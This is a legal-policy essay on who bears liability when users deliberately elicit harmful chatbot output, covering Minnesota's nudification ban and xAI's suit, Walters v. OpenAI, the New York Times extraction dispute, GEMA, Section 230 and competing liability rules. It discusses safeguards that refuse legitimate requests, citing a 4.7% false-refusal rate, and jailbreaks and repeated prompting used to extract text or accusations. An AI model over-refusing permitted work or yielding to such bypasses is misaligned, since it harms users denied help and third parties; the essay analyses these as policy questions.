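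The state is less consistent about parody. It says the law "fully exempts" parody because the image must be believable. But the test is whether people would believe the body part is real, and a picture can pass that test even when the scene is obviously a joke. Elsewhere in its memorandum, the state defends the ban by suggesting that someone who wants a satirical picture of a shirtless politician could make it in Photoshop, a suggestion it would not need if the law fully exempted parody.

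xAI's own terms of use have become an argument against it. The state contends that xAI cannot defend its users' right to nudify people, because it forbids them to do so and has sued users who did.

xAI also told the court that it had disabled Grok's nudification capability for users in Minnesota. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that the company blocked or restricted over 10% more image-editing prompts from the state as a result. If a capability that xAI prohibits everywhere could be switched off in one state, it is natural to ask why the company had left it on in the others. One possible answer is that Minnesota's definition goes further than xAI's policy, and that the extra blocking caught shirtless men and swimwear. The 10% figure does not show which explanation is right, because it doesn't separate abusive requests from harmless ones.

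### From the first order to the appeal

On 29 July, xAI asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that would have blocked enforcement before the law took effect on 1 August. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July. His two-page *Order* (Frank, 2026) gives as the reason that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law.

On 4 September, Frank also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law while the case continued. He found that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). He thought a company that genuinely feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner. The changes to Grok in Minnesota also counted against xAI, because they made an early penalty less likely.

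MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) shows that Frank did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. His ruling therefore doesn't support the view that a state may hold a provider liable regardless of what the provider knew. xAI appealed the same day, and a few days later Frank refused to suspend the law during the appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*).

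The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, disagreed with him about that. On 2 October it granted xAI an injunction that put the law on hold, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*, dated 4 October, refers to this order.

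Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes that the order was a single sentence without reasons. The judges may have doubted that the law is constitutional, or they may have disagreed with Frank only about the harm to xAI. By early December there were no reports that the court had lifted the injunction or decided the appeal, so the law remained on hold.

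## Provoked defamation and copying, and the lessons of platform law

In suits over false statements and copied text, the person who typed the request is often on the claimant's side, such as a journalist checking a story or an investigator gathering proof, whereas the people in the Grok pictures did not ask for them. The company can then argue that the claimant consented to the output, or that no ordinary user would have seen it. Consent can defeat a defamation claim outright, while the rarity of the output mostly affects how much it proves.

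### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of the gun-rights website AmmoLand, asked ChatGPT to summarize a complaint that the Second Amendment Foundation had filed against Washington State's attorney general. He gave it a link, and it replied that it could not open links. As Tedone (2026) recounts in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Riehl got a summary only after several failed attempts, and it was fictitious. It falsely said the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

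Riehl continued after a warning, but he wanted an accurate summary rather than a libel. The case still helps in judging deliberate elicitation because the outcome depended partly on what the user knew. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three reasons, each sufficient on its own.

One ground for the ruling was that the output had no defamatory meaning for the person who read it. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the judge asked what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have believed. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things and had seen repeated warnings that it does. The model's training data also ended before the foundation filed its suit. Within 90 minutes, Riehl knew the accusation was false.

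Goldman points out that if warnings alone defeat a defamation claim, suits of this kind are hardly worth bringing. The ruling does not go quite that far, because the judge also relied on Riehl's experience and doubts. A warning reaches only the person using the chatbot, so in the invented case, the people who read the man's post about his neighbor saw none. To hold the company liable for their reaction, the neighbor would have to show that the company is responsible for what the man did with the text.

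The judge also found that Walters could not prove fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and the judge refused to treat releasing a model known to make mistakes as negligent in itself. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not rebut him. Goldman notes that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard, so it will usually meet that standard.

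The neighbor is a private person, so in most states he would need to prove only negligence. He would have a stronger case than Walters did if he could show that other developers had a safeguard that OpenAI lacked, or that someone had already reported the same false accusation and OpenAI had not corrected it.

Finally, Walters had no damages to recover. He conceded that the output had not harmed him, and the ABA Journal reports that he could not get punitive damages because he had not asked for a correction or retraction. Anyone who finds a false accusation in a chatbot's output should therefore ask for a correction promptly. The company will then also know about the problem, and will find it harder to plead ignorance if the accusation appears again.

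*Walters* is a trial court's decision and does not bind other courts. Its facts were also unusually favorable to OpenAI. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025 over an AI-written search summary that falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River says that customers canceled contracts because of the summary. If it can prove that, it will have shown that readers believed the statement and that it lost money, neither of which Walters could show.

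### When the claimant asks for the libel

Under section 583 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a speaker has a complete defense to a defamation claim if the person defamed consented to the statement. The rule stops people from soliciting a defamatory statement in order to sue over it. Section 584 makes an exception for honest investigation. If a person hears that someone is spreading a lie about them and asks the speaker what it is, the question does not count as consent to the speaker repeating it.

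The rule can be hard to apply to undercover tests. In *Sleepy's v. Select Comfort* (2015), a mattress retailer had sent secret shoppers to hear what a supplier's sales staff said about it. The trial judge ruled that the retailer had consented to the answers, but a federal appeals court revived the slander claim. The extent of consent depends on how sure the claimant was of the answer, so a claimant who only suspected that a salesperson would say something defamatory has consented less fully than one who knew.

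A claimant who asks a chatbot, "What is known about me?" is making an honest inquiry, while one who tells it to write that he is a thief has consented to that text. A claimant who repeats a neutral question 500 times until one answer contains an accusation falls between the two. He could not know that any particular answer would defame him, but he kept asking in the hope that one would.

A claimant's own test has another weakness, because output that only he reads does not defame him. The test can still help show what other people probably saw. Suppose a plain question about him produces the accusation in 30 of 100 fresh conversations, and the provider's logs show that 50 strangers asked the same version the same question. About 15 of them probably got the accusation, and he can look for those conversations in the logs.

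Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google, saying that its models falsely accused him of serious crimes. In November 2025 Google asked a Delaware court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had misused developer tools to make the models hallucinate and had not identified anyone who believed the result. The second argument is stronger, because his choice of tool would matter much less if the same accusations also appeared in answers to ordinary questions.

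### The New York Times and the "hacking" charge

The best-known accusation of this kind came in a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had trained models on its articles without permission and that ChatGPT could reproduce passages almost word for word. It attached examples as Exhibit J. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products".

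Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024) quotes OpenAI's allegations that the newspaper made tens of thousands of attempts to get the results, exploited a bug, used "deceptive prompts" that broke OpenAI's terms of use, and had to enter parts of the articles it was trying to extract. "Hack" was a strong word for this, and Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law.

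The Times called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false", according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024) reports the newspaper's explanation that the first few words or sentences of an article were enough to make the model produce more of it. Such a prompt is less far-fetched than OpenAI suggested, because a reader stopped by a paywall can often see an article's opening lines. One example in the newspaper's complaint, reproduced in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, is even simpler and counts as a plain request on the scale of five grades. The user mentions being unable to get past the paywall and asks for the first paragraph of an article, and ChatGPT supplies it.

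OpenAI might have a contract claim against someone who breaks its terms of use, but the breach would not give it permission to copy. A copyright owner also doesn't usually authorize copying by sending someone to catch it. In *Olan Mills v. Linn Photo* (1994), a portrait company hired an investigator to have its copyrighted photographs copied at a shop. A federal appeals court held that the copies infringed, because the investigator's job was to detect the shop's copying, not to approve it. An investigator's request is less likely to defeat a copyright claim than a defamation claim, because in defamation law asking for the statement may amount to consent.

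So far, the way the newspaper obtained its examples has not kept them out of the case. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss a claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to infringement by users. Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets’ OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025) reports that he relied on the publishers' examples and their allegations of "widely publicized" infringement by users. At that stage he had to assume the complaints were true, so he did not decide how many attempts the examples had taken.

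In March 2026, OpenAI was still seeking the prompts behind Exhibit J and permission to question the newspaper's consultant under oath, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). Claimants can often resist such requests. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a suit by book authors, a California federal judge held in 2024 that prompts the authors' lawyers had devised were work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit that the other side normally can't demand. Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) explains that OpenAI had asked for all the results, including those that did not support the authors' claims. However, a claimant who withholds the failed attempts cannot use the successful ones to show how often a model copies.

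### How often ChatGPT copies

By September 2026, both sides had better evidence than Exhibit J. The table shows results that OpenAI reports in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which it asks Judge Stein to rule in its favor without a trial.

| Evidence | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 20 million | 24 verbatim copies |
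| OpenAI's ordinary prompts | More than 68,000 outputs about 710 works | No copies |
| OpenAI's adversarial prompts | More than 9,400 prompts aimed at 19 works | On average, 2.3% of a work's text |
| Prompts by three publishers' experts | More than 250 million | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works; on average, under 4.4% of the text of those works |

These figures support OpenAI's claim that people rarely use ChatGPT to read old news articles, but they measure different things. The 24 copies give a rate per conversation, and at that rate a billion conversations would produce about 1,200 copies. The 2.3% is an average share of text, and it would be the same if a model returned about 44% of one article and nothing from the other 18.

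The finding of no copies among 710 randomly chosen works is also weaker than it looks, because it rules out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about 0.4% of works. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* puts the number of articles at issue at 10.8 million, so the same prompts could still extract up to roughly 45,000 of them.

The rate may differ in logs from before OpenAI added a filter against copying. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce 88 million of those logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

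OpenAI now calls the newspaper's method "forced regurgitation" and "a clear misuse of our products" in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. Whether that matters depends on what the examples are meant to prove. If the model can complete an article from its opening lines, it has retained some of the text, even if ordinary users would not try this. To show that readers use ChatGPT instead of subscribing, the publishers need evidence of what ordinary users do. Market harm is one of the factors in fair use, the American defense that allows some copying without permission, so OpenAI's figures from real conversations are most useful on that factor.

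### X Corp. v. Media Matters

OpenAI used its accusation against The Times only as a defense, but X sued over a similar test. In November 2023 Media Matters, a progressive watchdog group, published screenshots of advertisements for companies such as Apple and IBM beside pro-Nazi posts on X. Several large advertisers then stopped advertising on the platform. X alleged that the group had manufactured the pairings by using an account that followed only extremists and big brands, then scrolling and refreshing until the advertisements appeared.

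X complained that the article misled advertisers into thinking such pairings were common, not that the screenshots were fake. In August 2024 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, refused to dismiss the suit, which accused Media Matters of business disparagement and of interfering with X's contracts. He had to assume that X's allegations were true, so the ruling shows only that such a claim can survive a motion to dismiss. Even so, a claim that survives can leave a small organization paying legal costs for years.

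A report that a chatbot "accuses innocent people of theft" may mislead readers if the tester needed 5,000 attempts to get one accusation. Disclosing the number of attempts, the wording of the prompts and the model version removes most of the basis for complaining that the report is misleading.

But X's users wrote the posts and its advertisers supplied the advertisements, so X's own system only paired them. When a chatbot invents an accusation, the developer's model writes the words. Even one genuine example shows that the model can produce such text, and a company cannot call the example false merely because such output is rare. X could also point to lost advertising, whereas a developer whose tester reports a weakness privately would struggle to show a similar loss.

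### GEMA v. OpenAI

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court had to decide whether the user or the company was responsible for copied output. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued over the lyrics of nine German songs. It had obtained them from ChatGPT with simple requests for each song's lyrics by name. OpenAI argued that the output existed only because a user had asked for it, so the user was responsible.

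On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on most of its claims. It held OpenAI responsible for the output because the company had chosen the training data, trained the model and run the service, while the users' requests, which named a song but did not supply its lyrics, had done little to determine the text.

That reasoning leaves more room for blaming users who do far more to determine the output, such as someone who pastes in half a song and uses a purpose-built jailbreak to get the other half. But the court also held that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics, because it had memorized them during training. On that view, OpenAI had infringed before anyone typed a request and GEMA's prompts merely revealed it, so a jailbreak would make no difference to that claim.

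Courts disagree about memorization. A week before the Munich judgment, the English High Court held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them. The Munich judgment was also open to appeal, so drafters should not treat it as a settled European rule.

In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a federal appeals court in New York held that when a cable company let customers record programs on its servers, the customer who ordered a recording made the copy, even though the company owned the equipment. OpenAI could argue that its users make the copies too. But a cable customer gets the program they chose, while someone who asks ChatGPT about an avalanche may get a newspaper's paragraphs without wanting or recognizing them. The argument is therefore stronger when the user deliberately sought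 the article.

### Section 230 and the source of the harmful words

The neighbor normally cannot sue a social network over the man's post because Section 230, a federal law, shields online services from liability for other people's content. The law does not protect a service that is itself responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the content.

The usual test, material contribution, comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). A website for finding roommates required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match people. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect these questions, because the site had materially contributed to the alleged discrimination. The court held that Section 230 did protect a blank box in which users could write whatever they liked, because the site had encouraged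 them to write something but not anything unlawful.

A chatbot's window is like that blank box until the model answers. In the invented case, the man supplied the false accusation of theft. If the model had only corrected his spelling, the provider could plausibly say that he supplied everything unlawful in the text. But if the model added the made-up newspaper quotation without his asking, Section 230 would be a much weaker defense, because that part came from the model.

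Henderson and colleagues argue that the answer depends on whether a system only quotes other people's pages or composes its own text. A system that only quotes is much closer to a search engine. A model that composes text predicts likely words and can produce an accusation that appears nowhere in its training data. They report that an early version of ChatGPT falsely stated that their co-author Lemley had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. He had written articles about trade secrets, and the model may have turned that association into an accusation. No other "information content provider", in the statute's phrase, had supplied the accusation.

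They oppose both broad liability and immunity for all AI output, and want the law to encourage companies to invest in specific technical protections. Their approach would add expense, because a judge would need expert evidence about a model's design before deciding whether the case could go ahead. Section 230 is valuable to websites partly because it often ends a suit before that expense.

Federal appeals courts have since divided over recommendation algorithms. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), one court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 did not protect the company from a claim that it had shown a dangerous challenge to a 10-year-old girl who died attempting it. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another held that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalize the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. Both cases concerned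 material that users had created, so a provider whose own model wrote the text has a weaker argument for immunity than either company. Nor can it rely on *Walters*, because OpenAI won that case on other grounds.

### Sony, Grokster and Cox

Copyright law has its own rules on when a company is liable for its users' infringement, and the Supreme Court narrowed that liability in 2026. In *Sony* (1984), the Court refused to hold the maker of the Betamax video recorder liable for customers' copying, because the machine had substantial lawful uses. In *Grokster* (2005), it held that two file-sharing companies could be liable because they had promoted their software as a tool for infringement. Lower courts also allowed claims against companies that knew of specific infringement and materially contributed to it.

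The U.S. Supreme Court rejected liability based on knowledge in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, had received 163,148 notices of suspected infringement in roughly two years. It had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion.

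On 25 March 2026 the Court ruled for Cox. A provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this by showing that the provider encouraged infringement, or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to those two situations. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, a provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who admits that another company cut him off after years of piracy. She would have kept liability available under the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, which sometimes lets a court infer intent from a defendant's near certainty about the result.

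A general-purpose chatbot has many lawful uses, so a developer that does not promote copying now has a strong defense to claims over its users' infringement. The Court also treated Cox's warnings and suspensions as evidence that the company discouraged infringement. In a product liability case, similar evidence can hurt a company by showing that it foresaw the misuse. A developer is therefore likely to present its ban on copying as proof of good intentions in a copyright case and play down the same ban in a product liability case.

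The effect on the newspapers' suit was quick. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that in June the Times gave up its claim over users' copying, which Exhibit J had helped to save in 2025, and that music publishers suing Anthropic had already dropped similar claims. In August Judge Stein dismissed the news publishers' material-contribution claims for good, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

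*Cox* does not settle whether a company is liable when it does the copying itself. Cox connected its customers to the internet and could not control directly what they did there. OpenAI collected the articles, trained the model on them and runs the system that writes each answer. The publishers can therefore sue OpenAI for its own copying as direct infringement, which does not require proof that the company knew of any user's plans or intended to help. *Cox* also does not apply to defamation or sexual images, which have different rules about fault.

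The claims over OpenAI's own copying now depend largely on fair use. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that the publishers have asked Judge Stein not to excuse the training on that ground. He had not ruled by 2 November, according to Rijo's (2026) *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

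## Dividing responsibility between developer and user

Courts have mostly handled these cases with rules that predate chatbots. A legislature writing a new rule for deliberate elicitation could decide how to divide the loss between the user and the developer. The four main positions on that division differ most over how much a careful developer should bear when someone defeats its safeguard.

### Four positions

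When Elon Musk blamed users for the Grok pictures, he took the position that the user alone should be held responsible. The best argument for this position is that the user chose the result, and that companies liable for their customers' wrongs will make their products less useful to everyone else. Congress accepted much the same argument in 2005, when it barred most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes that other people commit with their products. According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), liability for ordinary generative AI already falls mainly on the user, who controls the output by rewording requests and selecting results. The paper's example is a user who has ChatGPT draft a contract that contains errors. That user had a chance to check the output, unlike the neighbor in the invented case.

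Others want the developer to be strictly liable, so that it pays even if it was careful. At a hearing on AI agents that had hacked outside systems, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt this rule, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm and not require victims to prove a defect. Supporters can argue that the developer, unlike an injured stranger, earns money from the service, knows its weaknesses best and can spread the cost over all its customers.

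A third group would hold the developer liable only for carelessness. Henderson and colleagues defend a version of this rule for false statements. A company would be liable only if it had not used standard practices for reducing the risk, and following agreed best practices would protect it from suits. They reject strict liability because it might shut down a promising industry. One weakness of their rule is that a whole industry's standard practices can be lax. Krook describes a partial answer in English law, where following accepted professional practice is a defense only if the practice withstands logical scrutiny.

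Under the fourth position, the shares of responsibility depend on how much effort the bypass took and how much control each side had. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) rejects the choice between blaming only the user and holding the developer strictly liable. Yao would have courts use an AI agent's logs to find where it departed from what its user had authorized. A user who deliberately elicits harmful output has authorized it, so control counts heavily against them, except for anything the model added unasked. Krook would treat a jailbreak as breaking the chain of causation only if it was sophisticated. The developer would have to prove who the user was and that they had jailbroken the model, and perhaps also that its safeguards were sufficient.

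### Moral arguments about causing and enabling harm

The best philosophical support for holding the user alone responsible comes from *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They argued that a free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the causal link between the harm and anyone who acted earlier. In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, and as the flames die down, a second man pours petrol on them and the forest burns down. They conclude that the second man caused the forest fire. By the same reasoning, the user who wanted a lie about his neighbor caused the damage, and the developer only supplied the setting in which he acted.

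This reasoning applies less well to a teenager in crisis, whose act may be neither free nor informed. Hart and Honoré also accepted that people can be responsible for giving others an opportunity to do harm. In *Stansbie v. Troman* (1948), an English court held a decorator liable for a theft because he had gone out and left his client's front door unlocked.

A chatbot conversation also differs from the forest fire in the order of events. The first man had finished acting before the second arrived, but a provider is still running its service when the request comes in, and its model writes the text after the user's deliberate act. If the text contains a made-up quotation the user never asked for, he did not deliberately choose that part.

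Philosophers who write about complicity disagree about whether a helper must share the wrongdoer's aim. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), bases complicity on an intention to take part in what a group does together, and a developer that trains its model to refuse has no such intention. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), think that knowingly contributing to a wrong can be enough, and that the degree of complicity depends partly on how bad the wrong is and how much the contribution matters. On their view, a developer that leaves a publicly known jailbreak unfixed for months may be complicit even if it dislikes what users do with it, though the case against it is much weaker if nobody has warned it.

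People also have a duty not to enable foreseeable wrongs, even when they are not complicit in them. The law professor Robert Rabin used the phrase "enabling torts" in 1999 for cases in which a careless person makes someone else's wrong possible, for example by leaving keys in a car. This duty needs limits, or it would also cover libraries and knife makers. It is strongest when the wrong is likely and serious and a precaution would impose little burden. The provider of a hosted chatbot can refuse a particular request when a user makes it, a precaution that a knife maker lacks.

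These arguments support blaming both parties when the developer ignored a known weakness, but they don't determine what share of the blame each should bear. To divide the cost, a legislature also has to consider how each rule would change people's behavior.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, a law professor and later a federal judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should put a loss on the party who could have avoided it at the lowest cost. This rule works only if the party who bears the loss responds to it. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed asking who is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. The user seems to meet the first test, since not asking for a libel costs nothing, but a user who wants the harm is poorly placed to meet the second.

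In a 1980 article, the economist Steven Shavell studied accidents in which both the injurer and the victim can take care. He showed that strict liability gives victims too little reason to be careful unless their own carelessness counts against them, while a negligence rule can give both sides a reason. His model fits cases in which the user is the person hurt. When a user instead elicits a false story about a neighbor, the neighbor can do nothing to prevent it. Only the user and the developer can take care, so the law has reason to make both potentially liable.

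In 1986 Shavell analyzed injurers who cannot pay for the harm they cause. They take too little care because a court can collect only what they have. Prison and account bans can deter some users who cannot pay, but only if someone can identify them.

### What each rule leads a developer to buy

Suppose that when users bypass one model's safeguards, third parties suffer $10 million of harm each year. A safeguard costing $2 million a year would cut the harm to $4 million, and adding a second for another $5 million a year would cut it only to $3 million. Users can pay 5% of the losses. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that courts make no mistakes and every injured person sues.

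The combined cost of safeguards and remaining harm is $10 million with no safeguard, $6 million with the first, and $10 million with both. The first safeguard is worth buying because it prevents $6 million of harm for $2 million, but the second costs $5 million and prevents only another $1 million of harm.

The table shows what the developer would spend each year on safeguards and compensation. When the developer is liable, it compensates the injured people in full and recovers 5% of that compensation from the users.

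| Rule | No safeguard | First only | Both | Developer buys | Who bears the remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User alone | $0 | $2m | $7m | Neither | Of $10m, users $0.5m, injured people $9.5m |
| Developer if careless | $9.5m | $2m | $7m | First only | Of $4m, users $0.2m, injured people $3.8m |
| Developer strictly | $9.5m | $5.8m | $9.85m | First only | Of $4m, users $0.2m, developer $3.8m |

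Under the user-alone rule, the developer would spend $2 million and save nothing. Under the carelessness rule, a court compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, and finds the developer careless for omitting the first safeguard but not the second. Under strict liability, the developer makes the same comparison itself, because it pays for almost all the harm either way.

Strict liability and the carelessness rule lead to the same safeguard here, but different people bear the remaining $4 million loss. Under the carelessness rule, the injured people bear $3.8 million of it, as they would under the user-alone rule if the developer bought the first safeguard voluntarily. The best reason to prefer strict liability in this example is therefore compensation, since it prevents no more harm than the carelessness rule.

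Dividing losses by a fixed percentage can discourage the developer from buying safeguards. Suppose the developer always pays 30% of losses, however careful it is, and nobody covers the users' unpaid share. The developer pays $3 million with no safeguard and $3.2 million with the first safeguard ($2 million for the safeguard and $1.2 million in compensation), so it buys none. The first safeguard would save it money only if its share exceeded one-third.

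Letting the shares vary with the effort a bypass takes avoids this problem. If the safeguard makes most bypasses difficult instead of trivial, the developer's share might fall from 70% to 20%. Its total cost would then fall from $7 million to $2.8 million, because the safeguard reduces both the harm and the developer's share of it. However, the injured people would still bear $3 million of the remaining $4 million in harm, unless the developer also had to cover what users cannot pay.

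In the United States, juries would usually have to set these percentages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* tested how 199 mock jurors did so in scenarios about accidental harm. About 36% of them put some of the blame on the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, the juror then gave the victim or the user a larger share.

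That figure overstates the problem, because removing one party normally raises everyone else's share. When the researchers allowed for this, 27% of the cases still showed a shift from the company towards the victim or the user. They propose joint liability for companies and users who were careless with generative AI. They did not test deliberate elicitation, in which jurors would probably blame the user much more.

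### The cost of refusing legitimate requests

A safeguard that blocks harmful requests will also block some harmless ones. Suppose the first safeguard blocks legitimate help worth $5 million a year to users. The total cost with the safeguard is then $11 million: $2 million for the safeguard, $4 million of remaining harm and $5 million of lost help. Without it, the total is still $10 million, so the safeguard costs more than it saves. It would be worth buying only if the lost help were worth less than $4 million.

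The SecureBio test of GPT-6 Astra implies that the system blocked 4.7% of harmless biology requests. At that rate, a service that received a million such requests a year would refuse 47,000. If each refusal cost the user $85, the total would be about $4 million a year.

Under strict liability, the developer may adopt the safeguard anyway. If only $1 million of the lost help shows up as lost revenue, the developer's cost is $6.8 million with the safeguard and $9.5 million without it. The users refused help bear most of the loss and cannot sue. The carelessness rule avoids this mistake only if the court counts the refusals, which is difficult when only the injured person is in court. xAI's extra blocking in Minnesota, after the state made providers liable regardless of fault, may be a real example.

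The example also leaves out developers' fear that a court will misjudge their safeguards. A developer with this fear may refuse too many requests even under a carelessness rule, which is one reason Henderson and colleagues want agreed best practices.

### Rules that legislators have chosen or proposed

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, comes close to placing responsibility on the user alone. It forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intention of encouraging crime, self-harm or harm to others. A defendant cannot be held liable under the act for another person's prohibited use of its system. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so it gives an injured person no new claim. It does not settle whether that person can sue for negligence.

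California's AB 316, which took effect the same day, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can argue under comparative fault that other people share the blame. A developer sued over a jailbreak can therefore argue that the user was at fault.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before any harm occurs. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must assess and manage the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse." The act defines this as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behavior or interaction with other systems. A general-purpose chatbot is not automatically high-risk, but developers of the most capable general-purpose models must carry out adversarial testing and reduce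 systemic risks. The act does not give injured people a general right to compensation, and the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would make a developer strictly liable for an AI system that was unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". It would also make a "deployer", which includes someone using a system for personal purposes, liable for intentional misuse that causes harm. Because the bill covers reputational injury, the neighbor could sue both the man and the developer, but the neighbor would still have to show that the model was defective.

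The bill's rule for dividing losses needs redrafting. It makes each party "jointly and severally liable", which normally means liable for the whole loss, but only "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". If the user has no money, the developer would normally owe the whole loss under the first phrase but only its own share under the second. According to PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, the bill gained two cosponsors in March 2026 and has had no roll-call votes.

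Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill, the *RISE Act of 2025*, covers only errors that arise when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use AI to serve clients, though it is sometimes called immunity for AI developers. To qualify, a developer must publish the instructions that shape the model's behavior and details of its testing and limits, and it would get no protection for recklessness. The bill would not help a developer sued over the man's libel, because he was not serving a client. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, lists no action after the bill's introduction in June 2025. Both bills will lapse unless this Congress passes them before it ends in early January 2027.

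Later proposals in Congress mostly concern other kinds of harm. A bill by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would cover hacking by AI agents. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had not taken reasonable precautions. This is a negligence rule, though the penalties could be criminal as well as civil. Representative Lori Trahan wants to make it easier for third parties to sue developers through the CLAIM Act, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

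Senate negotiators have also discussed a duty to design AI products with the aim of preventing "catastrophic risks" (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). That duty would not cover a single libel. The same draft bill would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so anyone relying on the Texas or California act would need to check whether Congress has displaced it.

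### Open-weight models

Users can cheaply remove an open-weight model's refusals, and the developer cannot suspend or patch their copies, so a $2 million safeguard may not prevent any of the harm that determined users cause. The developer's most important decision is whether to release the weights. Before deciding, it can leave dangerous material out of the training data and test what the model does after someone has removed its refusals. Another company that hosts the model can filter and monitor its own service, and the usual arguments about hosted models apply to that company.

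When a user alters a model, holding the user alone responsible is simple in theory, because the alteration is the clearest evidence of intent. In practice, an injured person may have a claim against a user nobody can identify. Krook points out that an open model may not require an account, so there may be no name or chat log.

Strict liability would give an injured person someone to sue. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make the developer of an open-weight model strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later version for five years after release. The bill would exempt end users. That exemption might be sensible for someone who unknowingly runs a dangerous model, but a legislature would want to make sure other laws still apply to anyone who deliberately causes a catastrophe.

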